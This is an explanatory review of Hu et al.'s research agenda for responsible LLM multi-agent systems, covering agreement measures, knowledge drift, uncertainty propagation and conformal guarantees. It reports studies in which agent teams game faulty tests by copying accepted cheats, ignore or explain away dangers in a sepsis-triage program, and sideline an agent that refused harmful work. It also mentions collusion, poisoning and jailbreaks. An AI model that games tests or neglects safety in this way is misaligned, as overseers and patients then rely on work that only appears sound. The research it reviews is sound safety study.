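# Hu et al.'s research directions for responsible multi-agent systems built on large language models

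## What do Hu and his co-authors propose?

A multi-agent system is a set of programs, robots or people that act separately and exchange information while they pursue shared or competing goals. Computer scientists have studied such systems for decades, and engineers have recently begun to build them from large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets them answer questions, write code and follow instructions. In February 2025 nine researchers at the universities of Liverpool and Southampton, led by Jinwei Hu, published a paper on how to make these newer systems responsible, and they rewrote it that October. Their central claim is that agents that each behave well can still behave badly as a group.

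### Agents, teams and older systems

A language model on its own returns text. It becomes an agent when an engineer runs it in a loop to pursue a task over several steps, usually with a memory and tools such as web search. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) describe an agent by its underlying model, its role (set out in standing instructions), its tools, the other agents it can contact and any task it starts with. In their set-up, agents do not see each other's reasoning and share information only through messages or files in a shared folder.

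Engineers join agents in several ways. In a chain, each agent works on the output of the one before it. For example, one gathers facts, the next writes a draft and another edits it. In a team with a coordinator, one agent splits the job and hands out the pieces. The standard team that Srinivasan and colleagues tested has one project manager and eight coders, and the coders cannot write to each other. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and argue until they agree or a judge picks a winner.

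Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that are false. A common countermeasure is retrieval, in which a program searches outside documents and gives the model relevant passages before it answers. Retrieval reduces errors, but it also exposes the model to any falsehoods in those documents, including planted ones. In a group, one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles and asked factual questions about the original after each rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Some of that loss is presumably omission, since a humorous retelling drops details, and GPT-3.5 is an old model. Still, the result illustrates what Hu and his co-authors call knowledge drift, the gradual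 departure of agents' reasoning from the facts over many exchanges.

Older multi-agent systems had less room for this kind of drift. Programmers wrote the agents' rules by hand, and the agents exchanged messages in standard formats that declared each message's type, such as a request or a statement of fact. Engineers could check such a protocol before running it. Language-model agents write to each other in ordinary sentences, which two agents can read differently. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark*, Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues (2025) doubt that many of the new systems count as multi-agent systems, because they lack the autonomy, social interaction and structured environments that the theory of multi-agent systems assumes. If they are right, the older theory's guarantees may not hold for the newer systems.

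### The February paper

*Towards a Responsible LLM-empowered Multi-Agent Systems* is a position paper that reviews other people's methods and makes proposals but reports no experiments. Hu is a doctoral student at Liverpool under Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong. He presented a poster on the responsibility of language-model agents at the UKAIRS 2025 meeting, and has since published tests of some parts of the proposal, including a defence against hallucinations that spread from agent to agent.

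Hu and his co-authors count robots and people among the agents and ask for agreement among all of them. They want engineers to be able to measure that agreement and attach a probabilistic guarantee to it. Such a guarantee might be that the group's decisions stay within permitted limits in at least 95 cases out of 100. They list candidate measures without settling on one, and they prove no bound.

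They also want engineers to manage uncertainty within each agent and across the system. An agent may be unsure which retrieved document to trust or which step of a plan will work. If it passes on a guess without marking it as uncertain, it misleads the next agent. Existing methods mostly score one output at a time and ignore the exchanges that led to it.

Finally, Hu and his co-authors call for a moderator that is part automated and part human. Unlike conventional oversight, which only observes, it would check results against the measures of agreement and uncertainty and intervene when they go wrong. Its rules have to come from people who know the field in question. The authors note that majority voting among agents may be adequate for recommending articles, but in healthcare the dissenting minority may be the relevant experts.

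### Alignment and agreement

Hu and his co-authors use "alignment" to mean one agent's conformity to outside aims, such as human intentions or ethical norms. They use "agreement" to mean coherent behaviour and mutual understanding across the whole system, including the people in it. An experiment published in November 2026 shows how a system can have alignment without agreement.

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. Each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and which to discharge. Treatment costs $4,000 per patient, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program can meet both goals, so the experiment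 measures which one the agents sacrifice. The test set has 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so meeting the first goal requires treating at least 27 people. Even if all 27 have sepsis, the average cost is (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

Safety was worse in the teams. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Each coder had a module to write and tended to stay within it. Transcripts suggest that responsibility was diffused among the agents. Those in teams were less likely to check the assembled program for dangerous results, and those that noticed a problem were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to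 someone else.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. On average, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on the ethical one. In one simulated consultancy, when an agent refused to work on a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Refusals by single agents explain only about a fifth of the ethics gap for the main model, Opus 4.1. Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default", and they cite Hu and his co-authors for the view that researchers should study such groups as dynamic socio-technical systems.

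This is good evidence for Hu et al.'s claim that aligned agents do not guarantee an aligned system, but weaker evidence that the problem was a lack of agreement. The nine agents in the sepsis task were not in conflict, shared a goal and kept to a division of labour. A group chat only partly solved the problem, and only for some models. The reliable fix was to give one coder authority over the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification first. Hu et al. define agreement broadly enough to count this as restoring it, but in ordinary language it is closer to appointing a moderator. A definition this broad will cover almost any group failure after the fact, which makes it harder to turn into a measurement.

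### The challenges and their remedies

The table sets out the main challenges that Hu and his co-authors raise, mostly in the fuller form of the October paper.

| Challenge | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| Agents hold conflicting goals or knowledge | An explicit model of each agent's beliefs, desires and intentions |
| Knowledge drift over many exchanges | Uncertainty estimates that travel with the information, and proven bounds on drift |
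| A wrong view spreads as agents defer to a majority or an apparent authority | A moderator that applies formal checks, since a language model acting as judge may share the error |
| Collusion: agents coordinate for their own benefit, sometimes without discussing it | Monitoring while the system runs, in place of reading logs afterwards |
| Poisoned documents, and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) | Provenance records of where information came from, randomized smoothing, and removal of contaminated knowledge from the model |
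| Network attacks such as denial of service | Scrutiny that adjusts to risk or reputation |

Most entries in the right-hand column name a family of methods that researchers developed for single models or for other kinds of software. Hu and his co-authors acknowledge this in places. For example, they offer conformal prediction, which builds sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate, as a model for the whole field, but concede that few people have yet applied it across safety-critical multi-agent systems.

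### What changed in October

The rewrite is still a position paper, but it has a more combative title, *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, and a more elaborate structure. It now describes responsibility as a property of the system's whole life cycle, from design to maintenance, rather than a fixed constraint that engineers impose once. It also adds security to agreement and uncertainty as a third part of responsibility. Security covers collusion, poisoning and cyber attacks, which the February paper discussed but did not give a heading of equal rank.

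Each part needs both human values and measurable checks. Suppose an engineer can show that a group of medical agents gives a wrong recommendation in at most 3% of cases. That is a measurable check, but people must still judge whether 3% is tolerable, and the answer will differ between a reminder service and an intensive-care ward. Hu et al. want designers to write such judgements into the system as acceptance limits. This improves on the February version, which a reader could take to be aiming only for a low enough error rate.

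Hu and his co-authors also rate ten kinds of application against their requirements, and credit none with security safeguards. Only societal simulation, in which researchers fill a model society with artificial agents, gets full marks on agreement and governance. It is the best-rated kind, and its failures would seldom injure anybody directly. The ratings are the authors' own judgement, so they are better evidence of where the authors see gaps than of how safe any deployed product is.

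Human involvement, which many papers on AI oversight recommend without saying who does what, now has four stages:

- **Design:** regulators turn ethical principles into technical specifications and set the limits of acceptable behaviour.
- **Development:** technical experts build in the uncertainty estimates, the checks on agreement and the safety guarantees.
- **Deployment:** evaluators test whether the system works in real use and meets the needs of users and the standards of society.
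- **Maintenance:** monitors watch for new patterns of behaviour and adapt the system as requirements change.

Hu and his co-authors describe each role in a single sentence and do not address staffing or cost. Both matter because the authors call purely human intervention labour-intensive and impractical for large systems. They propose dividing the work, with automated moderators handling routine monitoring while people look for emerging problems and help the system recover.

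A new section takes up two objections. One is that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, cannot handle language models because they are enormous, partly random and hard to interpret. Hu and his co-authors accept that verifying a full multi-agent system is impractical, but point to a debate protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras in which a verifier checks only a fixed number of critical steps in the debaters' arguments. Their answer is in some tension with an earlier passage in the paper, which calls for formal verification to put bounds on knowledge drift. The protocol also applies only to systems structured as debates, which excludes a chain of agents or a team of coders.

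The other objection is that a model's internal probabilities may not capture what matters about the meaning of an answer. Hu and his co-authors largely agree. They favour measures that compare the meanings of several answers, together with a standard requiring AI systems to avoid negligent falsehoods.

### A different map of the same risks

Hammond and colleagues published their much longer report for the Cooperative AI Foundation in the same month as the February paper. They sort failures by the agents' incentives: miscoordination among agents with the same goal, conflict among agents with different goals, and collusion among agents that ought to compete. They add seven risk factors, such as network effects and the difficulty of making credible commitments. In one of their experiments, a model trained on American driving rules and another trained on Indian rules had to clear the road for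 an emergency vehicle. Each followed a valid convention, but together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Hammond and colleagues stress game theory, agents that belong to different owners, and who is liable when several agents cause a harm together. Hu and his co-authors say little about these matters because they mostly picture one system whose operator can install a moderator. They do propose a programme for measuring uncertainty inside that system and a set of human roles for running it, neither of which Hammond and colleagues develop. Hammond and colleagues also expected miscoordination to ease as models became more capable. In the study that included the sepsis task, the most capable model had the widest gap between team and single agent on that task but the narrowest on another.

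## Can language-model agents be brought to agree, and does agreement show that they are right?

Language-model agents often agree without any special effort by the engineer. Their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems, because agents can start with the same mistake or adopt one from another agent.

### Routes to agreement

Hu et al. divide existing methods into those that align an agent with people and those that align agents with each other. The usual way to align an agent with people is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model directly on examples of good responses. In self-improvement, the model works through a question several times and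 developers train it further on the answer it reaches most often, which treats agreement among its own answers as a sign of truth.

To seek agreement between agents, engineers can have a strong model write or grade training examples for a weaker one, or the reverse, or they can have the agents debate. They can also divide a task into pieces so small that the agents have little to disagree about. Another option is to give the agents a shared world model, a program that predicts what each action would lead to, so that they all plan from the same expectations.

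Hu and his co-authors call most of this work local because it improves individual agents without guaranteeing anything about the group. This criticism fits the training methods best. Debate involves several agents, but they can agree on a wrong answer. The developers of a method called Conformal Social Choice found that this happened unanimously in 23.9% of cases where the agents initially disagreed. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore measures separately how often disagreements end in consensus and how often that consensus is correct.

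### A warning that vehicles read differently

Agents may conflict because they have different goals. When two agents plan the same delivery, one may favour speed and the other safety. Agents may also conflict because they retrieved different documents or reasoned differently from the same ones. Hu et al. regard such conflicts as a normal feature of these systems, which engineers should manage rather than try to eliminate.

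Hu et al. give the example of a vehicle that warns others to "slow down due to road conditions". One vehicle might slow from 90 km/h to 80 while the next brakes to 40. To handle such cases, they want to extend the belief-desire-intention model. The philosopher Michael Bratman introduced this model in 1987 to describe human reasoning, and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff formalised it for artificial agents in the 1990s. In the model, an agent has beliefs about its environment, desires (its goals) and intentions (the actions it has committed to). *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies these terms to language-model agents, treating beliefs as the agent's memory and picture of the world, and intentions as its plans and queued tool calls.

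The extension has three layers. The belief layer fixes the meaning of the instruction. It might, for example, turn the warning into "drive at no more than 60 km/h for the next two kilometres", and every vehicle would work from that statement. This requires a common formal language for road warnings and a reliable translator from English into it. Hu et al. want formal verification here. Such verification exists for agents that follow rules written by a programmer. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a tool that checks such a program exhaustively and can prove, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. A language model has no written rules of this kind. A proof could show that a vehicle's control program obeys the 60 km/h limit, but not that the sender meant 60 km/h.

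The knowledge layer weighs conflicting information by the reliability of its source. Suppose that 20% of stretches of road are icy, and that vehicles send an ice warning on 90% of icy stretches and 10% of the others. A warning then raises the probability of ice to about 69%. If a weather service that reports a dry road for 30% of icy stretches and 90% of the others now reports this one as dry, the probability falls to about 43%. The calculation requires a record of how often each source has been right, and it is valid only if the sources err independently. Hu et al. suggest a Bayesian version of conformal prediction, which requires a set of similar past cases with known outcomes.

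The objective layer trades off goals. Suppose the only danger is ice, and the risk of a crash on ice is 1 in 1,000 at 90 km/h and 1 in 10,000 at 60 km/h. Slowing down adds one minute to the trip. With a 43% chance of ice, it prevents about one crash in every 2,600 trips, so it is worthwhile if a crash is worse than 2,600 minutes of delay. Most drivers would agree that it is, but an ambulance crew with a dying patient may give each minute more weight. Somebody has to choose these weights, and vehicles with different owners need either the same weights or a rule for combining them.

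Neither paper builds any of this. Each layer gets about a sentence of description, and the layers fit the original model loosely. Hu et al. match the knowledge layer to desires, although weighing evidence is a matter of belief.

### Measures that reward a shared mistake

The two papers list several ways to measure agreement. Each agent can keep a yes-or-no trust score for each neighbour and update it based on that neighbour's behaviour. Variance measures how far apart the final answers are, and semantic similarity measures how close they are in meaning. All three measures can indicate perfect agreement when every agent is wrong. For example, two teams of four agents might estimate the weight limit of a bridge whose true limit is 10 tonnes. In Team B, the agents that answered 9 and 11 distrust each other.

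| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, in tonnes | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 9, 10, 10, 11 |
| Positive trust scores | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Variance of the answers | 0 | 0.5 |
| Similarity of meaning (1 = identical) | 1 | below 1 |
| Error of the average answer | 8 tonnes | 0 |

Team A scores highest on every measure of agreement, but it would send an 18-tonne lorry over a bridge with a 10-tonne limit. MAgIC, one of the benchmarks Hu et al. list, avoids this problem by counting how often agents achieve their common goal, but this works only where somebody has already defined success.

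*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces false consensus to two causes. Agents with the same base model, training or prompts tend to make the same errors, and agents also conform to each other. The first cause can produce false consensus even when agents don't communicate. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a system that draws eight answers to each medical question from one small model. On a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed immediately in 746 cases, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Counting votes cannot separate the correct unanimous answers from the wrong ones, because all of them have eight votes.

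How a consensus forms is more informative than the final level of agreement. Wang and colleagues built a score from the record of the discussion, and it ranked a correct consensus above a wrong one about 70% of the time. The final level of agreement did so 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. They also presented counter-evidence to agents that had agreed unanimously. The agents abandoned wrong answers in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases, depending on the test, and right ones in 3.3% to 5.5%, so they kept most of the wrong answers.

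Eight answers from one model are hardly independent, so an obvious remedy is to use different models. This remedy relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies to agents. Under the theorem, if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a large enough majority is almost certainly right. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested whether errors are independent among models that judge which of two answers is better. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they provide about as much statistical information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. For ten judges built from five open-weight models, *r* was 0.206, so they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

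Better models still made correlated errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If the errors had been independent, a majority of the three would have been right about 98.2% of the time. The majority was actually right 93.3% of the time, so adding two judges improved accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

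### The learned measure

Hu and his co-authors also object that existing measures capture only a single moment. A team may settle on a different strategy depending on whether agent A or agent B proposes a plan first, and a score for the final state misses this. They want a measure that learns from the agents' interactions and adapts as these change. They suggest metric learning, in which a program learns from examples which cases to treat as alike, and submodular optimisation, a way of choosing a small but varied set of criteria. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (2026) already covers part of this, with a framework that follows agents' stated positions through their message histories and tracks both agreement and accuracy from round to round.

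It is harder to decide what data to train such a measure on. The two papers mention observed behaviour and interaction patterns. A program can learn from those alone which conversations end in consensus, but it also needs the right answers to learn which end in a correct consensus. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a related tool on records in which each agent's answer was labelled correct or incorrect. The labels let them estimate separately how a message affects its receiver when the sender is right and when the sender is wrong. Researchers can easily get such labels for school mathematics or medical exams. They are much harder to get for the trade-offs between ethics and performance that Hu et al. also want to measure, because people disagree about the right answer.

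Hu et al. want the system to optimise its agreement scores while it runs, but agents may then learn to raise those scores without improving the work.

### How errors travel

Conformity is the other cause of false consensus, and Hu and his co-authors attribute much of knowledge drift to it. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) measured it in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, using four small open-weight models and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. (Yibo Hu is not the lead author of the two position papers.) Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were split, and 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

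The comparison slightly understates how much helpful peers help, because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably the harder ones. The peers also gave no reasons for their answers, whereas real agents usually would. Models differed widely in how easily they were misled. Unanimous wrong peers overturned 95.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers but only 18.4% of Gemma-2-9B's. Asking the models to reason step by step made them harder both to mislead and to correct.

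*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports more reassuring results. It compares models with the people in psychologist Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, who conformed 32% of the time when a unanimous group gave wrong answers. Six models that could reliably solve the tasks on their own conformed in only 10.4% of cases. However, each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, which are the ones where an engineer is most likely to want a second opinion.

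Errors can also spread without pressure from a majority. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false figures in a chain of four agents that turns company filings into a financial report. In their illustration, a researcher agent gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. An analyst computes a growth rate from it, a writer explains the growth by supply-chain trouble, and a reviewer, which cannot see the filings and checks only whether the report is consistent with itself, approves the result. GPT-4o, also without the filings, detected 72.0% of the planted errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the last. Of the errors in the final reports, 23.7% escaped both GPT-4o and a program that compared figures with the true values.

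Singh and Pawar then tried automatic checks in different places. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors survived to the end, compared with 58.4% with a check on the finished report. Checks after every handoff cut survival to 16.2%. Part of this difference arose because the final check could only flag an error, while the earlier ones could pass on a correction. The result is still good evidence for Hu et al.'s view that engineers need to follow information through the system. Most of the reduction came from the check right after the first agent, before any agent had calculated anything from the false figure.

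### How cheating travels

Agents can copy misconduct as well as mistakes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution fails. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

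Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read each other's earlier submissions in a shared file, with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

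An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems that no honest agent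 could pass, so the percentages are not rates for ordinary work. The experiments do show that the same model, under the same rule, behaves differently after it sees that its teammates' cheating was accepted.

None of this required deliberate collusion. The behavior also shows that Hu et al.'s measures of agreement don't fully match their definition of it. The definition includes the people in the system, so a team that breaks its user's rule is not in agreement. But a team in which every agent cheats would still score well on trust and similarity, because those scores compare the agents only with each other.

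### Do these systems fit the theory?

La Malfa and colleagues object to the whole comparison with classical multi-agent systems. In the classical theory, an intelligent agent reacts to its environment, takes initiative and has social ability, which includes reasoning about other agents' goals, negotiating with them and enlisting their help. They accept that language models have the first two abilities but question the third, because developers train most models in isolation to answer users, and engineers then script their roles and decide who speaks when. In their view, many so-called multi-agent systems only pool answers, for example by majority vote. They also object that ordinary sentences are ambiguous, since "a car is coming" may be information, a warning or an order.

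Hu et al.'s belief layer would meet this last complaint, since it amounts to a return to the structured messages of older systems. The other complaints would remain even with all three layers. An engineer could add the layers to models that still send messages only when a coordinator calls them, and while the layers could make agents' goals explicit, they would not train a model to negotiate. La Malfa and colleagues would prefer to train models together from the start, in settings where they have to cooperate and compete. They acknowledge the opposing view, held by several large developers, that a coordinator and a fixed workflow are enough for most practical jobs.

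Vaid's experiments suggest that social ability may not be the first thing to worry about. The agents mostly read a shared file, yet their teammates' conduct still changed their own. The belief layer would not have helped, because the rule against cheating was already clear. The knowledge layer might have made matters worse. If it had judged teammates' reliability by how often the system accepted their work, it would have given extra weight to the agents that cheated.

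## Can the risk of error be tracked and bounded as agents pass work to one another?

Engineers can estimate how the risk of error builds up from one agent to the next. Under narrow conditions, they can also guarantee how often a group's final set of possible answers will include the right one. Hu et al. want both in one system, but researchers have mostly developed them separately.

In February 2025, Hu and colleagues asked for uncertainty estimates that are passed along with the information, proven bounds on knowledge drift, and software that automatically assembles the evidence for those bounds. In October, they replaced the request for software with a formal model of how the whole system moves from state to state, so that a monitor could track the system's uncertainty while it runs.

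An estimate might be that a particular answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. It can be useful even if the true chance is 35%, as long as riskier answers get higher estimates. A guarantee might be that at most 5% of answers of a certain kind will be wrong, and it comes with a proof and a list of conditions.

### Estimating inherited risk

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how likely an output is to be wrong. For a single output, an engineer can look at the probabilities the model gave to each word, ask the model how confident it is, or sample several answers and compare their meanings. None of these methods accounts for errors in the model's input. An agent may be confident in a growth rate that it calculated correctly from a false figure.

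In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish producing an uncertainty score from passing it to whoever must act on it. If a component drops the score when it hands over its work, human reviewers later in the process cannot recover it. Xia and colleagues list formal rules for combining uncertainty across components among the open problems.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, propose one such rule and cite Hu et al.'s February paper among their reasons for needing it. They draw a run as a graph in which each output is a point and arrows show which earlier outputs its author read. The risk at each point is

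rᵥ = 1 − (1 − uᵥ) ∏ (1 − αₚᵥ rₚ)

Here rᵥ is the probability that output v is wrong, and uᵥ is the probability that its author makes a new mistake. An earlier output that the author read is labeled p, and rₚ is the probability that p is wrong. The acceptance rate αₚᵥ is the probability that the author accepts p if p is wrong. The sign ∏ means to multiply the bracket after it over all such p. In words, an output is right only if its author makes no mistake of its own and accepts no wrong input.

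Suppose three agents work in a chain and each has a 10% chance of making a fresh mistake. The final risk then depends on how critically they read each other:

| Chance of accepting a wrong input | Risk after agent 1 | Risk after agent 2 | Risk after agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 19% | 27.1% |

In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, four painters each work three-eighths of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each painter works in total. The answer is 189. One agent got this right, but two others divided it by four. A fourth agent, whose job was to summarize, followed those two and put its own uncertainty at 10%. The rule raised that estimate to 47%.

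Liu and colleagues tested the rule on teams of four agents built from small open models, using questions in school mathematics, medicine and programming. They measured AUROC, the probability that a wrong output gets a higher risk score than a right one, where guessing scores 0.5. Compared with the agent's own uncertainty score, the rule improved AUROC by a median of 7.3% for final answers and an average of 6.1% for intermediate outputs. The rule raised AUROC from 0.600 to 0.791 in one set-up but lowered it from 0.535 to 0.498 in another. A second measure, of how well accuracy improves when the most uncertain outputs are discarded first, rose by a median of 41% for final answers and an average of 48% for intermediate outputs. These percentages are inflated because several of the starting scores were close to zero.

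The rule assumes that errors reach an agent independently. Suppose two agents accurately copy a source that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a third combines their reports without adding errors. The true risk is still 10%, but the rule counts the source twice and gives 19%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that independence can also fail when a misleading message both causes new errors and makes the receiver less critical.

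The acceptance rate is another weak point, because each agent reports its own. These reports do carry information, since receivers given a wrong input repeated the error in 5.0% of cases when their reported acceptance was lowest and in 97.3% when it was highest. Yet setting every acceptance rate to 1 lowered AUROC by less than 0.01 in seven of nine comparisons. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding up the earlier risks rather than from knowing which messages an agent accepted. These results also do not support a bound, because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank outputs by risk, and a system could do well even if outputs with a score of 22% were wrong half the time.

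Under this rule, messages can raise an agent's risk but never lower it below the agent's own uᵥ, even when another agent sends a correct answer. IE-Prop, a tool Ganguly and colleagues trained on labelled records, removes this restriction. It starts from the receiver's own risk, expressed as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of being wrong). For each message, it then adds one learned adjustment for when the sender is right and another for when the sender is wrong, weighted by the sender's estimated risk.

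For example, suppose a receiver has a 10% risk of error on its own and has rewritten the sender's calculation. Suppose also that the model has learned that such a rewrite adds 0.5 to the log-odds of error if the sender was right and subtracts 1 if the sender was wrong. The receiver's risk is then about 12% when the sender's risk is 20%, but about 7% when the sender's risk is 60%, because the rewrite has probably corrected a mistake. PropUQ-MAS, by contrast, can never give the receiver a lower risk when the sender's risk is higher.

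Averaged over the systems that Ganguly and colleagues tested, IE-Prop's AUROC was about 0.05 higher than that of a model that reads only the receiver's text. PropUQ-MAS still did better than IE-Prop in some tests with the largest model. The models tested range from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, so the learned adjustments may not carry over to frontier models. Ganguly and colleagues also apply IE-Prop only to completed runs. PropUQ-MAS needs no training and updates its estimate as each output arrives, which suits Hu et al.'s wish for monitoring during a run.

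### Guarantees from past cases

Conformal prediction provides a real but limited guarantee. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies it to debates between models, in a method called Conformal Social Choice. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discuss a multiple-choice question for four rounds. In each round, every model gives a probability for each option, and a program averages the three models' probabilities.

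The "split" version of conformal prediction sets aside some questions with known answers for calibration. For each one, the program records the shortfall, which is 1 minus the average probability that the models gave to the right answer. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 95%, the program uses the 95th smallest shortfall as its threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the program keeps every option with an average probability of at least 0.3 for a new question. The system acts on the remaining option if there is only one, and passes the options to a person if there are several.

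The proof requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new question's shortfall is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the right answer. The models' stated probabilities do not have to be accurate, but poor ones lead to larger sets.

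Wang and colleagues tested Conformal Social Choice on 4,158 questions from eight professional and academic subjects. On 586 of them, the three models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The method flagged 81.9% of these cases by returning more than one option, but it also flagged 31.9% of the correct unanimous answers. Nearly 15% of all unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 4% of those it did not flag.

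Simpler rules did about as well on the same cases:

| Rule for flagging a unanimous answer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set has more than one option | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Top average probability is below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Top average probability is below a tuned threshold | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Probabilities are too spread out (tuned threshold) | 80.0% | 35.1% |

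The conformal method's advantage is therefore the proof and the list of remaining options, rather than better detection. The proof guarantees only that the right answer is in the set at least 95% of the time on average, so the rate could be 99% on easy questions and 80% on hard ones. It does not guarantee that an answer left alone in its set is 95% likely to be right. When the system acted as soon as a single option remained, its accuracy before the final round ranged from 90.0% in law to 96.8% in chemistry. In law it could act on only 6.2% of questions and sent the rest to a person.

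The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance, not to a system that stops at the first round with a single option. Exchangeability is harder to secure in practice than in a test that splits one set of questions at random. It can fail when the questions change, when a developer replaces one of the models, or when an attacker chooses the inputs. The method does not identify which agent introduced a mistake, because it uses only the group's average probabilities.

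A follow-up, *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), addresses when to stop a debate. The program reduces each debate to two numbers: the highest average probability and its lead over the second highest. It finds several hundred past debates with similar values and checks how often the group was right. From that rate it subtracts one margin for the small sample and another for differences between the debates, and it acts if the result is still high enough. This limits the probability that the system acts and is wrong, even though the stopping round varies.

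This approach requires two further assumptions, that the margin for differences is large enough and that the two numbers leave out little that matters. Wang and colleagues allow two percentage points for what the numbers leave out. They report that the system used 9% to 12% of its permitted errors on the datasets where it acted. This low usage is mostly a result of how they chose each limit, which they set so that errors on held-out training data would use at most a tenth of it.

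All this work came after Hu et al.'s first paper. In February 2025, Hu and colleagues wrote that guarantees in the style of conformal prediction "have been used to ensure collective decisions align with a specified confidence level". They cited two works from 2024, one by Wang, He and Kantaros on planning for teams of robots and one by Vishwakarma and colleagues on decisions by open-world agents. Even a sound guarantee for a robot planner covers only that planner, on tasks like the ones used to calibrate it. Hu and colleagues are more careful in the October version, where they cite only the robot paper and no longer claim that such guarantees have already been used this way.

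### Does noise stop errors from spreading?

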